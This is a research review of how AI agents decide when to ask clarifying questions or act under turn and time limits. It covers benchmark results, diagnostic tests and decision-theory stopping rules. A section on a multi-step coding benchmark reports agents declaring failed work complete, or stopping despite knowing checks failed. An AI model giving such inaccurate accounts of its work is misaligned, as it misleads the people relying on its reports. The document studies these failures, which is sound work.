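Agents that ask too many questions are much easier to find than agents that run out of turns. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete tasks by removing details from tasks in the three benchmarks that Gulati and colleagues used. Agents could question a simulated user, who answered only questions about the missing details and told the agent to use its judgement on anything else.

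Across all three benchmarks, no model averaged as many as two questions in the runs where it asked anything. On tasks that can take dozens of actions, that is far too few to use up a budget, so these results show excess questions and not exhaustion. The models still differed a lot. On MCP-Atlas, the benchmark with many real tools, the results were:

| Model | Runs with a question | Questions in those runs | Gain in pass@3 | Gain per question |
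|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 1.73 | 32 points | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 1.11 | 32 points | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 1.10 | 31 points | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 1.06 | 26 points | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 1.05 | 21 points | 0.15 |

The gain per question is the rise in pass@3, in percentage points, divided by the total number of questions the model asked across all its runs. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from being able to ask questions, but GPT-5.2 asked roughly two and a half times as many.

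A language-model judge also read the runs that contained questions. It found unnecessary questions in 38% of those runs for GPT-5.2 and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. It found that GPT-5.2 had asked too little in 21% and Gemini 3 Flash in 31%. These last two figures understate the problem because they leave out runs in which the agent never asked a question.

Frequent asking helped on SWE-Bench Pro, the software-repair benchmark. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its pass@3 rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs, and its pass@3 stayed at 79%. GPT-5.2's results on MCP-Atlas therefore don't show that it asks too much in general.

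Gain per question is an average, so it can hide how little the last few questions add. Pu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas with different descriptions of the user. Gain here means the increase in the share of each task's checkpoints that the agent completed.

| Description of the user in the prompt | Questions | Gain | Average gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only if essential | 124 | 16.7 points | 0.13 |
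| None | 186 | 23.3 points | 0.13 |
| Busy but available | 241 | 23.8 points | 0.10 |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points | 0.09 |

Going from 124 to 186 questions added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per extra question. Going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 per extra question. The average gain per question fell only from 0.13 to 0.09. These are separate sets of runs, so chance could explain some of the difference, but the extra questions seem to have added much less than the average suggests.

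#### A benchmark where models ask too little

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that the ten language models it tested tend to answer too soon. Each of its 6,120 short conversations starts with an ambiguous request, such as "Recommend a good movie", and at every turn the model must choose between asking and answering. On the opening request, where the right choice is to ask, the models asked 77% of the time on average.

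The results after the user replies are less one-sided. The simulated users come in six types, and averaging the ten models' scores for each type gives:

| User's reply | Right choice | Models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 66% |
| Refuses to clarify | Answer | 44% |
| Vague or partial | Ask again | 77% |
| Off topic | Ask again | 84% |
| Contradictory | Ask again | 79% |
| Factually wrong | Ask again | 73% |

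At this point, the models were more likely to ask when they should have answered than to answer when they should have asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the right choice after only 14.5% of refusals, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 37% of precise replies. Qwen 2.5 7B, by contrast, tended to answer regardless of what the user had said, so it was right after 97% of precise replies but only 37% of vague ones.

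Luo and colleagues also report that models become more prone to answering too soon as conversations get longer. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the scores for later turns seem to require the earlier choices to be correct as well. Such scores would fall with length even if the models chose equally well at every turn. For o3, accuracy was 71.8% on the first turn and 64.2% on average in the test by user type. Multiplying the two gives 46.1%, which is exactly its reported score for the second turn. The other nine models fit the same pattern to within about a percentage point.

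The labels for the right choice are also disputable, because they come from the type of user and not from a list of what each request requires. A model that asks a second question after a precise reply may sometimes have a good reason. The conversations last only two or three turns and have no turn budget, so they can't show a model running out of turns.

The results on refusals are still the most relevant here, because an agent that responds to a refusal by asking again could keep asking until it runs out of turns. The problem seems fixable, at least in short conversations. Luo and colleagues built a system around Llama 3.1 8B that tracks which details are missing and guesses the type of user. Correct choices after a refusal rose from 44% to 82%, though the system used five model calls per decision.

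## Testing whether a failure is one of reasoning or of budgeting

An agent that runs out of turns may have failed at reasoning, meaning it could not have worked out what to do however many turns it had. Or it may have failed at budgeting, meaning it could have worked out what to do but spent its turns on other things and did not act in time.

An agent that failed at reasoning needs a better model, better tools or clearer instructions, while one that failed at budgeting its turns may need only a higher turn limit or a better rule for when to act. Evaluators can't tell from a log what an agent could have done, so they have to change something about the episode and see whether the result changes.

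| Test | Result if reasoning failed | Result if budgeting failed | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise the limit | Success stays flat | Cut-off episodes become successes | Extra turns bring new information; an agent that never stops asking also stays flat |
| 2. Vary the number of questions allowed | Success hardly changes | Success peaks at a middle number | Long conversations can distract the agent |
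| 3. Force an answer at the last turn | The answer is wrong | The answer is often right | The agent may guess, or may lack a necessary fact |
| 4. Supply the missing facts at the start | The agent still fails | The agent succeeds | The facts also save turns and show what matters |
| 5. Change only the stopping rule | The agent still fails | The agent succeeds | The new rule may also change what the agent asks |

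### Test 1: raise the limit

Suppose we let Agents A and B, the invented meeting assistants, continue to turn 12 instead of stopping them at turn 8. Agent A's successes rise from 60 to 90. Agent B's stay at 60, because B ended its 40 failed episodes itself at turn 3. So in 30 of its 40 failures, A could do the task but needed more turns. We still can't classify the other 10, because at turn 12 an agent that can't do the task may look the same as one that keeps asking about things it already knows. A also uses fewer turns per success with the higher limit. Even if all 40 episodes used the four extra turns, A would take 780 turns for 90 successes, or 8.7 each, compared with 10.3 before.

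This version of the test continues the same episodes, but many experiments restart them from the beginning with a higher limit, so the agent may succeed the second time by chance. If an agent has a one-in-ten chance of solving each task it failed, it will solve about a tenth of them on a second attempt even if the limit stays the same. Evaluators should therefore also rerun the failures at the old limit.

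Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, had no such control, but their result is still informative because so few runs recovered. They tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles, in which the agent works out what a compiled program does in order to find a hidden string. Of 852 failed runs, 50% used up their money, 25% gave up and 19% reached a cap on planning rounds. The researchers then relaxed the limit, or discouraged the habit, that had ended a run:

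| Model | Change | Failures of that kind | Solved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Budget raised from $3 to $5 | 28 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | Budget raised from $3 to $5 | 29 | 10% |
| GPT-5 | Planning rounds raised from 30 to 50 | 9 | 11% |
| Codex | Prompt to persist | 47 | 15% |
| Codex | Prompt to persist and not give up | 41 | 10% |

The remaining runs either used up the larger allowance or ran into the next limit. Codex, for example, stopped giving up and reached the cap on rounds instead. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked competence rather than resources. The samples are small (14% is 4 runs out of 28, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 31%). Luck could account for some of the rescues, which would strengthen that conclusion.

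Their analysis of where runs stalled is consistent with this. On the harder of the two puzzle sets, solved and unsolved runs were equally likely to work out the program's control flow (54% each), but 76% of solved runs recognised its core algorithm, compared with 46% of unsolved ones. A language-model judge made these classifications and agreed with a human expert on 88% of such labels in a sample of 15 runs. The timing fits too, since 85% of all solves came within five minutes.

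In the software-repair experiment with Kimi K3, by contrast, doubling the limit let nearly all the runs that had been cut off succeed. But the repair tasks were easy and these puzzles were hard, so neither result is much evidence about agents in general.

#### A plateau at ten steps

*EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls per question. Each of its 102 tasks is a chain of questions about figures and tables in scientific papers, which the agent has to find for itself. The agent succeeds at a task only if it answers every question correctly.

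Success rose when the limit increased from 5 to 10 calls and hardly changed from 10 to 15. Failures caused by the limit dropped sharply and then levelled off. Five calls were evidently too few, and most of the failures that remained at ten seem to have another cause.

That cause isn't necessarily reasoning, because the test's design hides some of the effect a longer limit could have. The agent has no tools on the last question and must work from what it has stored, so extra calls can't directly help it answer. GPT-5.2, the most successful model, answered 88% of the earlier questions correctly but only 59% of the last ones. When Dong and colleagues allowed tools on the last question, success rose substantially, so some agents that had seemed unable to answer only needed to look at a paper again.

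#### What each limit permits

A low limit can also make a task impossible for any agent, in which case failure is not evidence of poor reasoning or poor budgeting. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, checked for this. They compared small Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning, which here rewards a model when its whole attempt succeeds. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts.

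| Task and full limit | Model | 25% of limit | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, 10 turns | Before training | 34.0 | 43.5 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| | After training | 29.2 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| Database queries, 10 turns | Before training | 23.1 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 33.5 |
| | After training | 23.1 | 32.2 | 37.4 | 46.0 |
| Grid navigation, 70 turns | Before training | 30.3 | 49.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
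| | After training | 28.7 | 55.1 | 68.1 | 72.4 |
| Function calls, 24 turns | Before training | 3.0 | 15.6 | 21.2 | 26.4 |
| | After training | 2.5 | 17.6 | 27.0 | 30.2 |

In the programming and database tasks, every turn is a complete submission, so a perfect agent could solve every task at any of these limits. Zhu and colleagues determined which tasks could be solved within each limit by using the shortest path for navigation and the official solutions for function calls. The resulting upper bounds on success fall at tight limits, but both models stayed well below them.

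The bounds rule out impossible tasks as the main explanation, but they assume an agent that gets everything right the first time. A real agent learns from each failed submission. If it solves a programming task on turn 9, it may have relied on test results it didn't have on turn 2, so the success doesn't prove that it knew what to do on turn 2 and was slow to act.

A separate experiment suggests that this kind of recovery explains much of what training added. The researchers put both models in the same intermediate states and sampled 16 next actions from each. The trained model's average action was better than the untrained model's in only 46.8% of programming states. After the researchers introduced an error, it was better in 67.3% of states, and the trained model finished the task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model. Recovering from an error takes turns, so training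 helped most when the turn limit was high. A test at only a quarter of the limit would have suggested that training made the model slightly worse at programming.

#### A limit that agents don't reach

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where success doesn't rise with more turns for a different reason. In most of its benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, the model must work out a hidden value and can ask for one missing fact per turn. Each problem is missing one to four necessary facts. The researchers cap the conversation at 10 turns and report that the cap has no significant effect on whether models obtain enough information.

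In these failures, the models often stop before they have enough information. Raising a limit can't help an agent that stops before reaching it, so the simplest reading of Test 1 would count these as reasoning failures even when the agent stopped too early. The models nearly always notice that something is missing, but they underestimate how much. When a logic problem was missing two facts, their guesses at the number missing were too low more than four times as often as too high.

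The benchmark also includes 20 Questions, with the usual 20 turns. Models ruled out most candidates early, but their later questions did little to separate the similar ones that remained, so more turns would probably not help much.

### Test 2: vary the number of questions allowed

Allowing an agent fewer questions should help if it fails because questions use up its turns, while allowing more should help if it fails because it lacks facts. Under a fixed turn limit, these two effects together should make the success rate peak at some middle number of questions. An agent that can't do the task even with the facts should have roughly the same low success rate however many questions it is allowed.

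Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, found a peak of this kind. They gave τ-bench agents vague customer requests and added a clarifier, a second model that can ask the customer a question after each tool call. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for this role with the reward

R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

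Here G is a text describing the customer's real goal, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. The reward is positive if the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to G, negative if it lowers that probability, and zero if no question is asked.

Without the clarifier, the agent succeeded on about 15% of tasks, and allowing two questions did not improve this. The success rate rose as the allowance grew from 6 to 16 questions, peaking at over 21%. Beyond 16, it levelled off or fell, most clearly on the airline tasks.

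The way success changes with the allowance fits the budgeting hypothesis, but the length of the conversations doesn't. They averaged 26.5 steps with an allowance of 6, when success was still rising, and 25.1 with the largest allowances, when it had stopped. If questions had been crowding out actions, the conversations should have been longest where success fell. Deng and colleagues instead blame distraction, because redundant exchanges fill the agent's context with text it doesn't need. The clarifier's allowance also doesn't limit all questions, since the agent can still write to the customer directly.

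The peak may be partly noise. The average gives the set of 115 retail tasks the same weight as the set of 50 airline tasks, so a single airline task changes it by one percentage point, and many of the original airline tasks are flawed. A cleaner test would fix the turn limit, vary only the number of questions, and report how many failed runs reached the limit at each setting.

An agent can also ask the same number of questions in fewer turns by putting several in one message. Huang and colleagues held the total number of questions constant and varied how many the model could ask at once. On the logic and gene-regulation problems, models often obtained more of the necessary facts when they spread their questions over more turns, perhaps because one answer can show what to ask next. Putting every question in one message gives up that advantage. The loss is probably small when the task is to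 schedule a meeting, because the date and the guest list are separate matters.

On school-level mathematics problems, being limited to one question per turn made models worse. They often stopped too early and guessed.

### Test 3: force an answer at the last turn

An agent that is still gathering information when it reaches the turn limit may already be able to answer correctly. The evaluator can test this by blocking questions and tool calls on the last turn, requiring an answer, and grading it.

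In *AdaTurn*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built this into the training of agents that answer questions about detailed images by zooming in on one region after another. They noticed that an earlier agent, Mini-o3, often issued another zoom request when it had no turns left and so never answered. In AdaTurn, the software discards such a request and begins the model's next thought with a statement that its budget has run out and it must answer from what it has seen.

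| Accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL, no zooming | Mini-o3, 4 turns | AdaTurn, 4 turns | Mini-o3, 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualProbe, easy | 39.1% | 42.4% | 61.2% | 67.0% |
| VisualProbe, medium | 26.0% | 36.7% | 47.6% | 50.4% |
| VisualProbe, hard | 23.9% | 26.5% | 39.0% | 48.0% |
| MME-RealWorld | 57.3% | 50.1% | 64.0% | 65.5% |

On these four sets, AdaTurn at 4 turns recovered between 58% and 90% of what Mini-o3 lost when its limit fell from 32 turns to 4. The share was lowest on the hard images, where four turns may be too few to find the relevant detail. On MME-RealWorld, Mini-o3 with four turns did worse than AdaTurn's base model, Qwen2.5-VL, did without zooming. The difficulty of the images is unlikely to explain that result, and Mini-o3 would probably have scored higher if it had answered immediately.

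However, Liang and colleagues retrained the model, so this isn't a pure test of the budgeting hypothesis. They trained it with limits between 4 and 12 turns and told it the limit in advance, so it may have searched better as well as finished on time. One of their comparisons suggests that it did, because training only the forced answer worked less well than training the whole attempt, although both versions beat Mini-o3 at four turns. A purer test would force Mini-o3 to answer without retraining it.

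Forced answers can also be wrong. In one example, the question was which way a person in a plaid shirt was facing in a crowded park. Four turns of zooming never clearly isolated that person. When the software demanded an answer, the model described someone else and said "left", which was incorrect. This doesn't show that the model reasons badly, since it had not found what it needed. To interpret a forced answer, the evaluator also has to check whether the agent had enough information:

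| | Forced answer right | Forced answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent had enough information** | Budgeting failure | Reasoning failure |
| **Agent lacked a necessary fact** | Lucky guess | Failure to get the fact, for whatever reason |

MT-InfoSeek makes this check possible because Huang and colleagues record whether the facts a model has obtained allow only one answer, separately from whether its answer is correct. Without such a check, forcing a model to answer will always look helpful on a benchmark where only answers can score, because some guesses will be correct.

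For an assistant that takes actions, forcing an answer would mean forcing it to act. If we forced Agent A to book at turn 8, some of its 40 unfinished requests might end in the right meeting and others in a wrong one, so the test should run on a copy of the calendar. One turn may still not be enough if the agent has yet to look up when people are free.

### Test 4: supply the missing facts at the start

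Giving the agent every fact in the first message removes the need to ask questions. If it still fails, missing information can't have been the only problem. Huang and colleagues did this with their logic problems. Models answered correctly when given the missing values, so they failed the incomplete versions because they didn't obtain those values, not because they couldn't draw the conclusion.

By contrast, the customer-service agent in the information-gain study failed most tasks even when given the customer's full intentions. It succeeded on 20% of retail tasks and 16% of airline tasks, up from 16.5% and 14.3% with vague requests. With full intentions it had nothing left to ask, so better questions alone could not have fixed most of its failures. Some may still have been failures of budgeting, because an agent can also waste turns on lookups.

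Deng and colleagues treat the full-information score as an upper limit on what the agent can do. Yet their clarifier scored higher on the airline tasks, 17.3% against 16%, and they suggest that agents handle information better when it arrives in stages. With 50 tasks, that difference is less than one task, so it is weak evidence. The suggestion also conflicts with the finding by Laban and colleagues that models do much worse when instructions arrive in pieces.

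Supplying the facts also saves the agent turns. If the meeting assistant no longer needs to ask about the day, the length and the attendees, it saves up to three turns, and it might succeed because of those turns rather than the facts. Reducing the limit by the number of questions saved would correct for this, so for an assistant that asks one question per turn, the limit would drop from 8 to 5. The facts also act as a hint, because a user who mentions only the day, the length and the names has shown which details matter.

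Evaluators also need to test the model without the missing facts, because a model that does well with the full facts might not have needed them. Huang and colleagues report that, on the medical benchmark MediQ, a 30-billion-parameter model answered roughly 60% to 70% of cases correctly from the initial, incomplete description.

A variation on this test holds the whole conversation constant. The same researchers gave different models the questions and answers from completed games of 20 Questions and asked each to name the target. Stronger models named it more reliably from the same record. The models didn't have to decide what to ask or when to stop, so budgeting can't explain the difference.

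### Test 5: change only the stopping rule

The most direct test keeps the model, questions and turn limit the same and changes only the rule that decides whether the agent asks again or acts. If the success rate rises, the model was capable of the task and the old rule was causing failures. Sun's Decision-Centric agent is an imperfect example because it also differed in how it asked questions.

The clarifier experiments are imperfect for the same reason. Training changed both when the clarifier spoke and what it said, so some of the gain in success may come from better questions. With the same 8-billion-parameter agent, training the 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier cut its questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task and raised the agent's success rate from 14.9% to 17.8%. Deng and colleagues also tried the trained clarifier with four other agents. Across all five, success averaged 27.3%, compared with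 23.6% without a clarifier and 23.0% with an untrained 8-billion-parameter clarifier that asked twice as often.

The results for the agent DeepSeek-V3.2 are easier to interpret. It succeeded 39.7% of the time with the trained clarifier, which asked 0.7 questions per task, and 39.6% of the time with the untrained one, which asked 2.7. The extra questions, about two per task, made no visible difference to its success.

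The prompts telling Codex to persist also changed a stopping rule, but in the opposite direction. Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, and the prompts rescued only 10% to 15% of those runs, so giving up was mostly a symptom of failure rather than its cause. An agent that appears from its log to have stopped too soon might still have failed if it had continued.

In a stricter version of the test, the evaluator saves the state before each turn of an episode and makes the same model act immediately from each saved state. If the episode ended at turn 8 with the model still asking questions, but acting at turn 5 produces the right meeting, a better rule for when to stop asking could have saved it. If acting fails at every turn, no such rule would have helped with those particular questions.

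This method needs repeated attempts at each turn. Suppose an agent has an independent 10% chance of booking the right meeting by luck at each of eight turns. The chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the evaluator would wrongly blame the stopping rule more than half the time. The evaluator could avoid this by requiring success in most of several repeats from the same state.

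### Agents that stop with budget left

All five tests begin with an agent that ran out of turns, but many agents fail without exhausting any budget. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine recent models 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 dependent requests. The agent had two to four hours for each request and built on its own code from the previous one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step of a project in 18.5% of attempts.

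Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used 24% to 37% of the time allowed, leaving well over an hour unused. Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro ran out of time more often, in 39% and 24% of their failed steps.

To find out why agents stopped, the researchers examined a sample of 2,157 final reports:

| Final report on a failed step | Share |
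|---|---|
| Called the work complete and named no failing check or missing requirement | 52% |
| Named failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway | 26% |
| Gave no final report | 19% |
| Gave the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |

Agents in the largest group probably believed they had finished. They had often tested the code only against their own reading of the specification, so they didn't notice when they had misread it. This is closer to a reasoning failure. The agents that knew about a problem and stopped anyway had a median of 66 minutes left, which looks more like a bad stopping rule. In one run, an agent saw that its program returned an invalid number where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

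It isn't clear that more time would help either group. When a model passed a step in some sessions and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long, with a median ratio of 1.05. Zeng and colleagues say they can't tell from their runs whether a larger budget would help, because failing agents seldom used up the one they had.

These limits are in hours rather than turns, and there is no user to question, so we can't infer from the figures how often a meeting assistant with eight turns runs out. The pattern also doesn't hold for all coding agents, since 69% of the failures on the reverse-engineering puzzles ended at a limit on money or rounds. Still, the results mean evaluators should check how episodes ended before testing for budgeting failures. If an agent stops early with the wrong result, as B does, they should test whether it would have noticed its mistake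 if made to check.

### Is budgeting just another kind of reasoning?

An agent deciding whether to ask another question has to work out what it knows, what is missing and how many turns the rest of the task will take. One could argue that this is reasoning like any other, so a "budgeting failure" is a failure to reason correctly about whether to ask.

When Huang and colleagues asked models directly how many facts were missing from a logic problem, average accuracy fell below 50% when two or more were missing. A model that underestimates how many facts it needs will stop too soon because of a reasoning error.

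Training agents to cope with tight limits also seems to improve their actions, not just their timing. Zhu and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning with a random limit for each task, from 10% to 100% of the full limit. Compared with ordinary training, this raised success by an average of 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the limit and 1.3 points at the full limit. On the programming tasks, the quality of individual actions had declined during ordinary training but held steady or rose slightly when the limit varied. So these agents did better with few turns at least partly because they chose better actions.

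Reasoning and budgeting therefore should not be treated as two separate faculties, although tests can measure the skills involved separately. Models that all solve the logic problems when they have the facts differ widely in whether they obtain those facts. In 20 Questions, models given identical answers differ in what they conclude from them. A single reasoning score would miss both differences.

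The distinction also helps developers decide what to fix, provided that the test conditions are reported with it. Agent A's 30 rescued episodes are budgeting failures at a limit of 8 turns and successes at 12, although the agent is the same. "Succeeded when the limit rose to 12" describes those episodes more precisely than "budgeting failure" and identifies the change that made them succeed.

Different tests can give different results for the same episode, and the differences often help locate the fault. For example, a scheduling assistant might ask who should attend, get the answer and keep asking. Raising the turn limit won't fix this, but making it book on the last turn will, which suggests the problem is how it decides when to stop asking. If an assistant books correctly only when the first message contains every detail, the problem is probably in its questions. If it has every detail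 and plenty of turns but still books the wrong meeting, changing the budget is unlikely to help.

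## When to stop asking, and whether agents do

An agent has a bad stopping rule if it keeps asking when it already has every detail, or if it books on a guess when a quick question would have settled the matter. In decision theory, the same rule covers both cases: the agent should ask only if the expected improvement in the result, compared with acting now, outweighs the downside of asking.

### What a question is worth

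Let b be the agent's beliefs about what the user wants, with a probability for each possibility, and let V(b) be the expected result of the best action under those beliefs. If the agent asks question q and hears answer y, its beliefs become b_y. The value of information is the expected improvement:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The sum runs over the possible answers. If asking costs c, the agent should ask when VoI(q) > c and act otherwise.

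Suppose a correct booking is worth 1, a wrong one −0.5 and no booking 0, and the meeting assistant is missing only the date. If three dates are equally likely, booking one of them now has an expected value of ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × (−0.5) = 0, the same as not booking. If the assistant asks and the user names the date, it can book correctly. Asking the question subtracts c, so asking is worth 1 − c, which is better than booking now whenever c is below 1.

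Now suppose earlier messages have made the assistant 95% sure that the user means Thursday. Booking Thursday has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.925. An answer can raise that by at most 0.075, so asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for a question is smaller.

The decision to ask depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on the agent's confidence. If a wrong booking were worth −5, perhaps because it sends invitations to a client's whole board, booking at 95% confidence would be worth 0.70 and the same question would be worth 0.30. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold would treat both cases the same way.

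Partial answers are worth less. With three equally likely dates, "Is it Thursday?" gets a yes one time in three, and the agent can then make a booking worth 1. After a no, two dates remain, and guessing between them is worth 0.25. The question is worth ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.25 = 0.5, half as much as "Which day?" A question is worth nothing if no answer to it would change the booking.

### When turns are running out

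A turn limit changes the calculation, because a question also uses up a turn. With n turns left, the best the agent can expect is

V_n(b) = max{ A(b), max over q of [Σ P(y) V_{n−1}(b_y) − c] }, with V_0 = 0

where A(b) is the expected result of the best immediate action, including doing nothing. On the last turn, a question leaves no turn in which to use the answer, so it is worth 0 before its cost. An assistant that is 95% sure should book. One with three equally likely dates can't expect more than 0 whatever it does.

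Most tasks need more than one turn after the last answer, so questions lose their value earlier. In the budget review example, the last useful answer arrives at turn 5, so a question at turn 6 can't help, however much information the assistant still lacks.

The formula also accounts for later questions, which matters when facts are useful only in combination. Suppose there are three equally likely dates and three equally likely lengths. Learning only one detail leaves a one-in-three guess about the other, which is worth 0, so an agent that valued questions one at a time would ask neither. Planning both questions together gives 1 − 2c, and asking them in one message gives 1 − c if that message burdens the user no more than a single question.

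### How sure is sure enough?

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) studied the decision to commit in a simpler problem. A prize worth 1 is in one of several boxes, and each box has a known probability of holding it. The agent can commit to a box, which ends the game, or check one first. Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.8 the first check reduces the prize by a fifth.

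At each step, the agent only needs to consider the box most likely to hold the prize. Call that probability q. Committing to the box is worth q. Checking it first is worth γ[q + (1 − q)V′], where V′ is the value of continuing with the other boxes if this one is empty. When two boxes are left, one check always reveals where the prize is, so V′ = 1 and checking is worth γ. In that case, the agent should commit if q is at least γ.

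Ding and colleagues give γ as the threshold for committing with any number of boxes, but their recursion gives a lower threshold when three or more remain. A failed check then leaves the agent unsure which of the other boxes is right, so checking is less useful. For example, with γ = 0.8 and probabilities of 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11, committing is worth 0.78, while checking the most likely box first is worth 0.8 × (0.78 + 0.22 × 0.8), or about 0.76. The agent should commit, even though 0.78 is below γ.

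The researchers gave 100 three-box problems to Qwen3-8B, a small model. The model followed the best policy in 94% of problems when the prompt included the probabilities, and in 23% when the prompt left them out. The low score is partly unavoidable, since no agent could know which box was most likely without the probabilities. When the prompt included the probabilities but step-by-step reasoning was switched off, the model followed the best policy in only 20% of problems. So a small model can apply the rule if it reasons step by step and is given the probabilities.

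The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks, where the numbers had to be estimated. In one, the model could answer a factual question from memory or retrieve a document first for a reduced reward. Estimates of its chances of answering correctly with and without the document raised its average reward from 0.283 to 0.293.

### Results in four domains

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built the rule into agents that question a simulated user. At each turn, a language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want. Looking only one question ahead, it predicts the possible answers to each candidate question and how each answer would change those probabilities. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, then asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

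The four tasks were guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, choosing a flight based on a customer's past choices, and shopping online with details removed from the request. A correct diagnosis earned 10 points, and a correct animal guess earned 1. The alternatives were to act at once, ask a fixed number of questions, let the model decide for itself, or ask until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold.

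The table gives scores for GPT-4.1 after deducting 0.05 per question. Dong and colleagues combine the first two tasks into one score, so those rows are calculated from the accuracies and question counts they report.

| Task | Questions asked under the rule | Score with the rule | Acting at once | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 11.5 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.17 (confidence threshold) |
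| Diagnosis | 8.0 | 7.40 | 0.60 | 7.30 (ten questions) |
| Flights | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 (two questions) |
| Shopping | 1.7 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 (acting at once) |

On any one task, the rule did about as well as the best alternative, even though that alternative was picked after the results were in. Its main benefit was that the same rule worked for both low and high stakes. A fixed ten questions per case suited diagnosis but was too many for the animal game. In one animal game, the rule stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence, while a 90% threshold would have required 17. In one diagnosis, the threshold stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease, while the rule continued to the thirteenth and reached the right one.

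The paper reports that the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but its tables show at least five shortfalls, three of them small. The two larger ones were with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and diagnosis games, when the penalty for each question was high. At a penalty of 0.10, the rule scored 1.38, against 2.28 for a confidence threshold. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, against 0 for never asking. An agent with accurate beliefs can't lose on average by following this rule, because it asks only when it expects to gain, so the negative score suggests that Gemini overestimated how much the answers would help.

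### A person's time and an agent's turns

A question takes some of the user's time and some of the agent's turns. So far we have combined these into a single number, but either can run short without the other. Looking up the answer takes a turn but none of the user's time.

Suppose the assistant has a 60% chance of finding the usual meeting length in an old invitation, and needs three turns to finish once it knows the length. With five turns left, it can try the lookup first and still have time to ask if that fails. With four left, it has time for only one of the two, and asking is safer because a failed lookup would leave too few turns to ask and then finish.

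*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses this choice for several agents that put their questions to the same person. In each period, an agent can search for its missing fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send a question and carry on while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The analysis assigns separate penalties to searches, notifications, answers and delays.

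An agent with nothing else to do should keep searching while it waits for the person as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

Here q(k) is the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures, η is the cost of the person's answer, w is the cost of one period's delay, a is the chance that the person is available, and c is now the cost of a search. A successful search avoids the cost of the person's answer and of an average wait of 1/a periods. In one of the paper's examples, the first search has a 30% chance of success, and after four failures the chance falls to about 4%. With η and w at 1, a at 0.5 and c at 0.1, the agent should stop searching after five failures.

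When to send the question is a separate decision. In the same example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for notifying the person is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three failed searches if it is 8.

The model also shows why a low question count isn't necessarily good. Suppose an agent's first search has a 50% chance of success and will show whether the records contain the fact. If the agent has no other work, it should search first and ask only if that fails, so the person answers half the time. If it also has one unit of other work, it should ask immediately. Half the time the person is available and answers while the agent works. Otherwise the agent searches and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The person now answers 75% of the time, although the agent behaves optimally in both cases.

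When several agents have questions for one person, which question the person should answer first can depend on what else is waiting. In one example, task A is urgent and has a 75% chance of being settled by a search, while task B is less urgent and has only a 10% chance. The person should answer A first. But if a third task arrives that only the person can settle, they should answer B first, because a search will probably settle A and leave them free for the third task.

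Wang and colleagues turned this into a policy that counts the delay each question causes other agents. In a test with real language-model agents, each handling a purchase, the person was available a quarter of the time and searches had a high cost. Under the policy, agents made 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per four purchases. Under a version that ignored delays to others, they made no searches and asked 4.0 questions. The policy's costs were 11% lower on average, though the saving varied widely across the ten sets of purchases. When the person was always available and searches had a high cost, the two versions had equal costs.

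### Recognising a failed run too late

Following the rule under a limit takes several skills, which researchers have mostly tested one at a time. The first is judging whether there is still time to finish.

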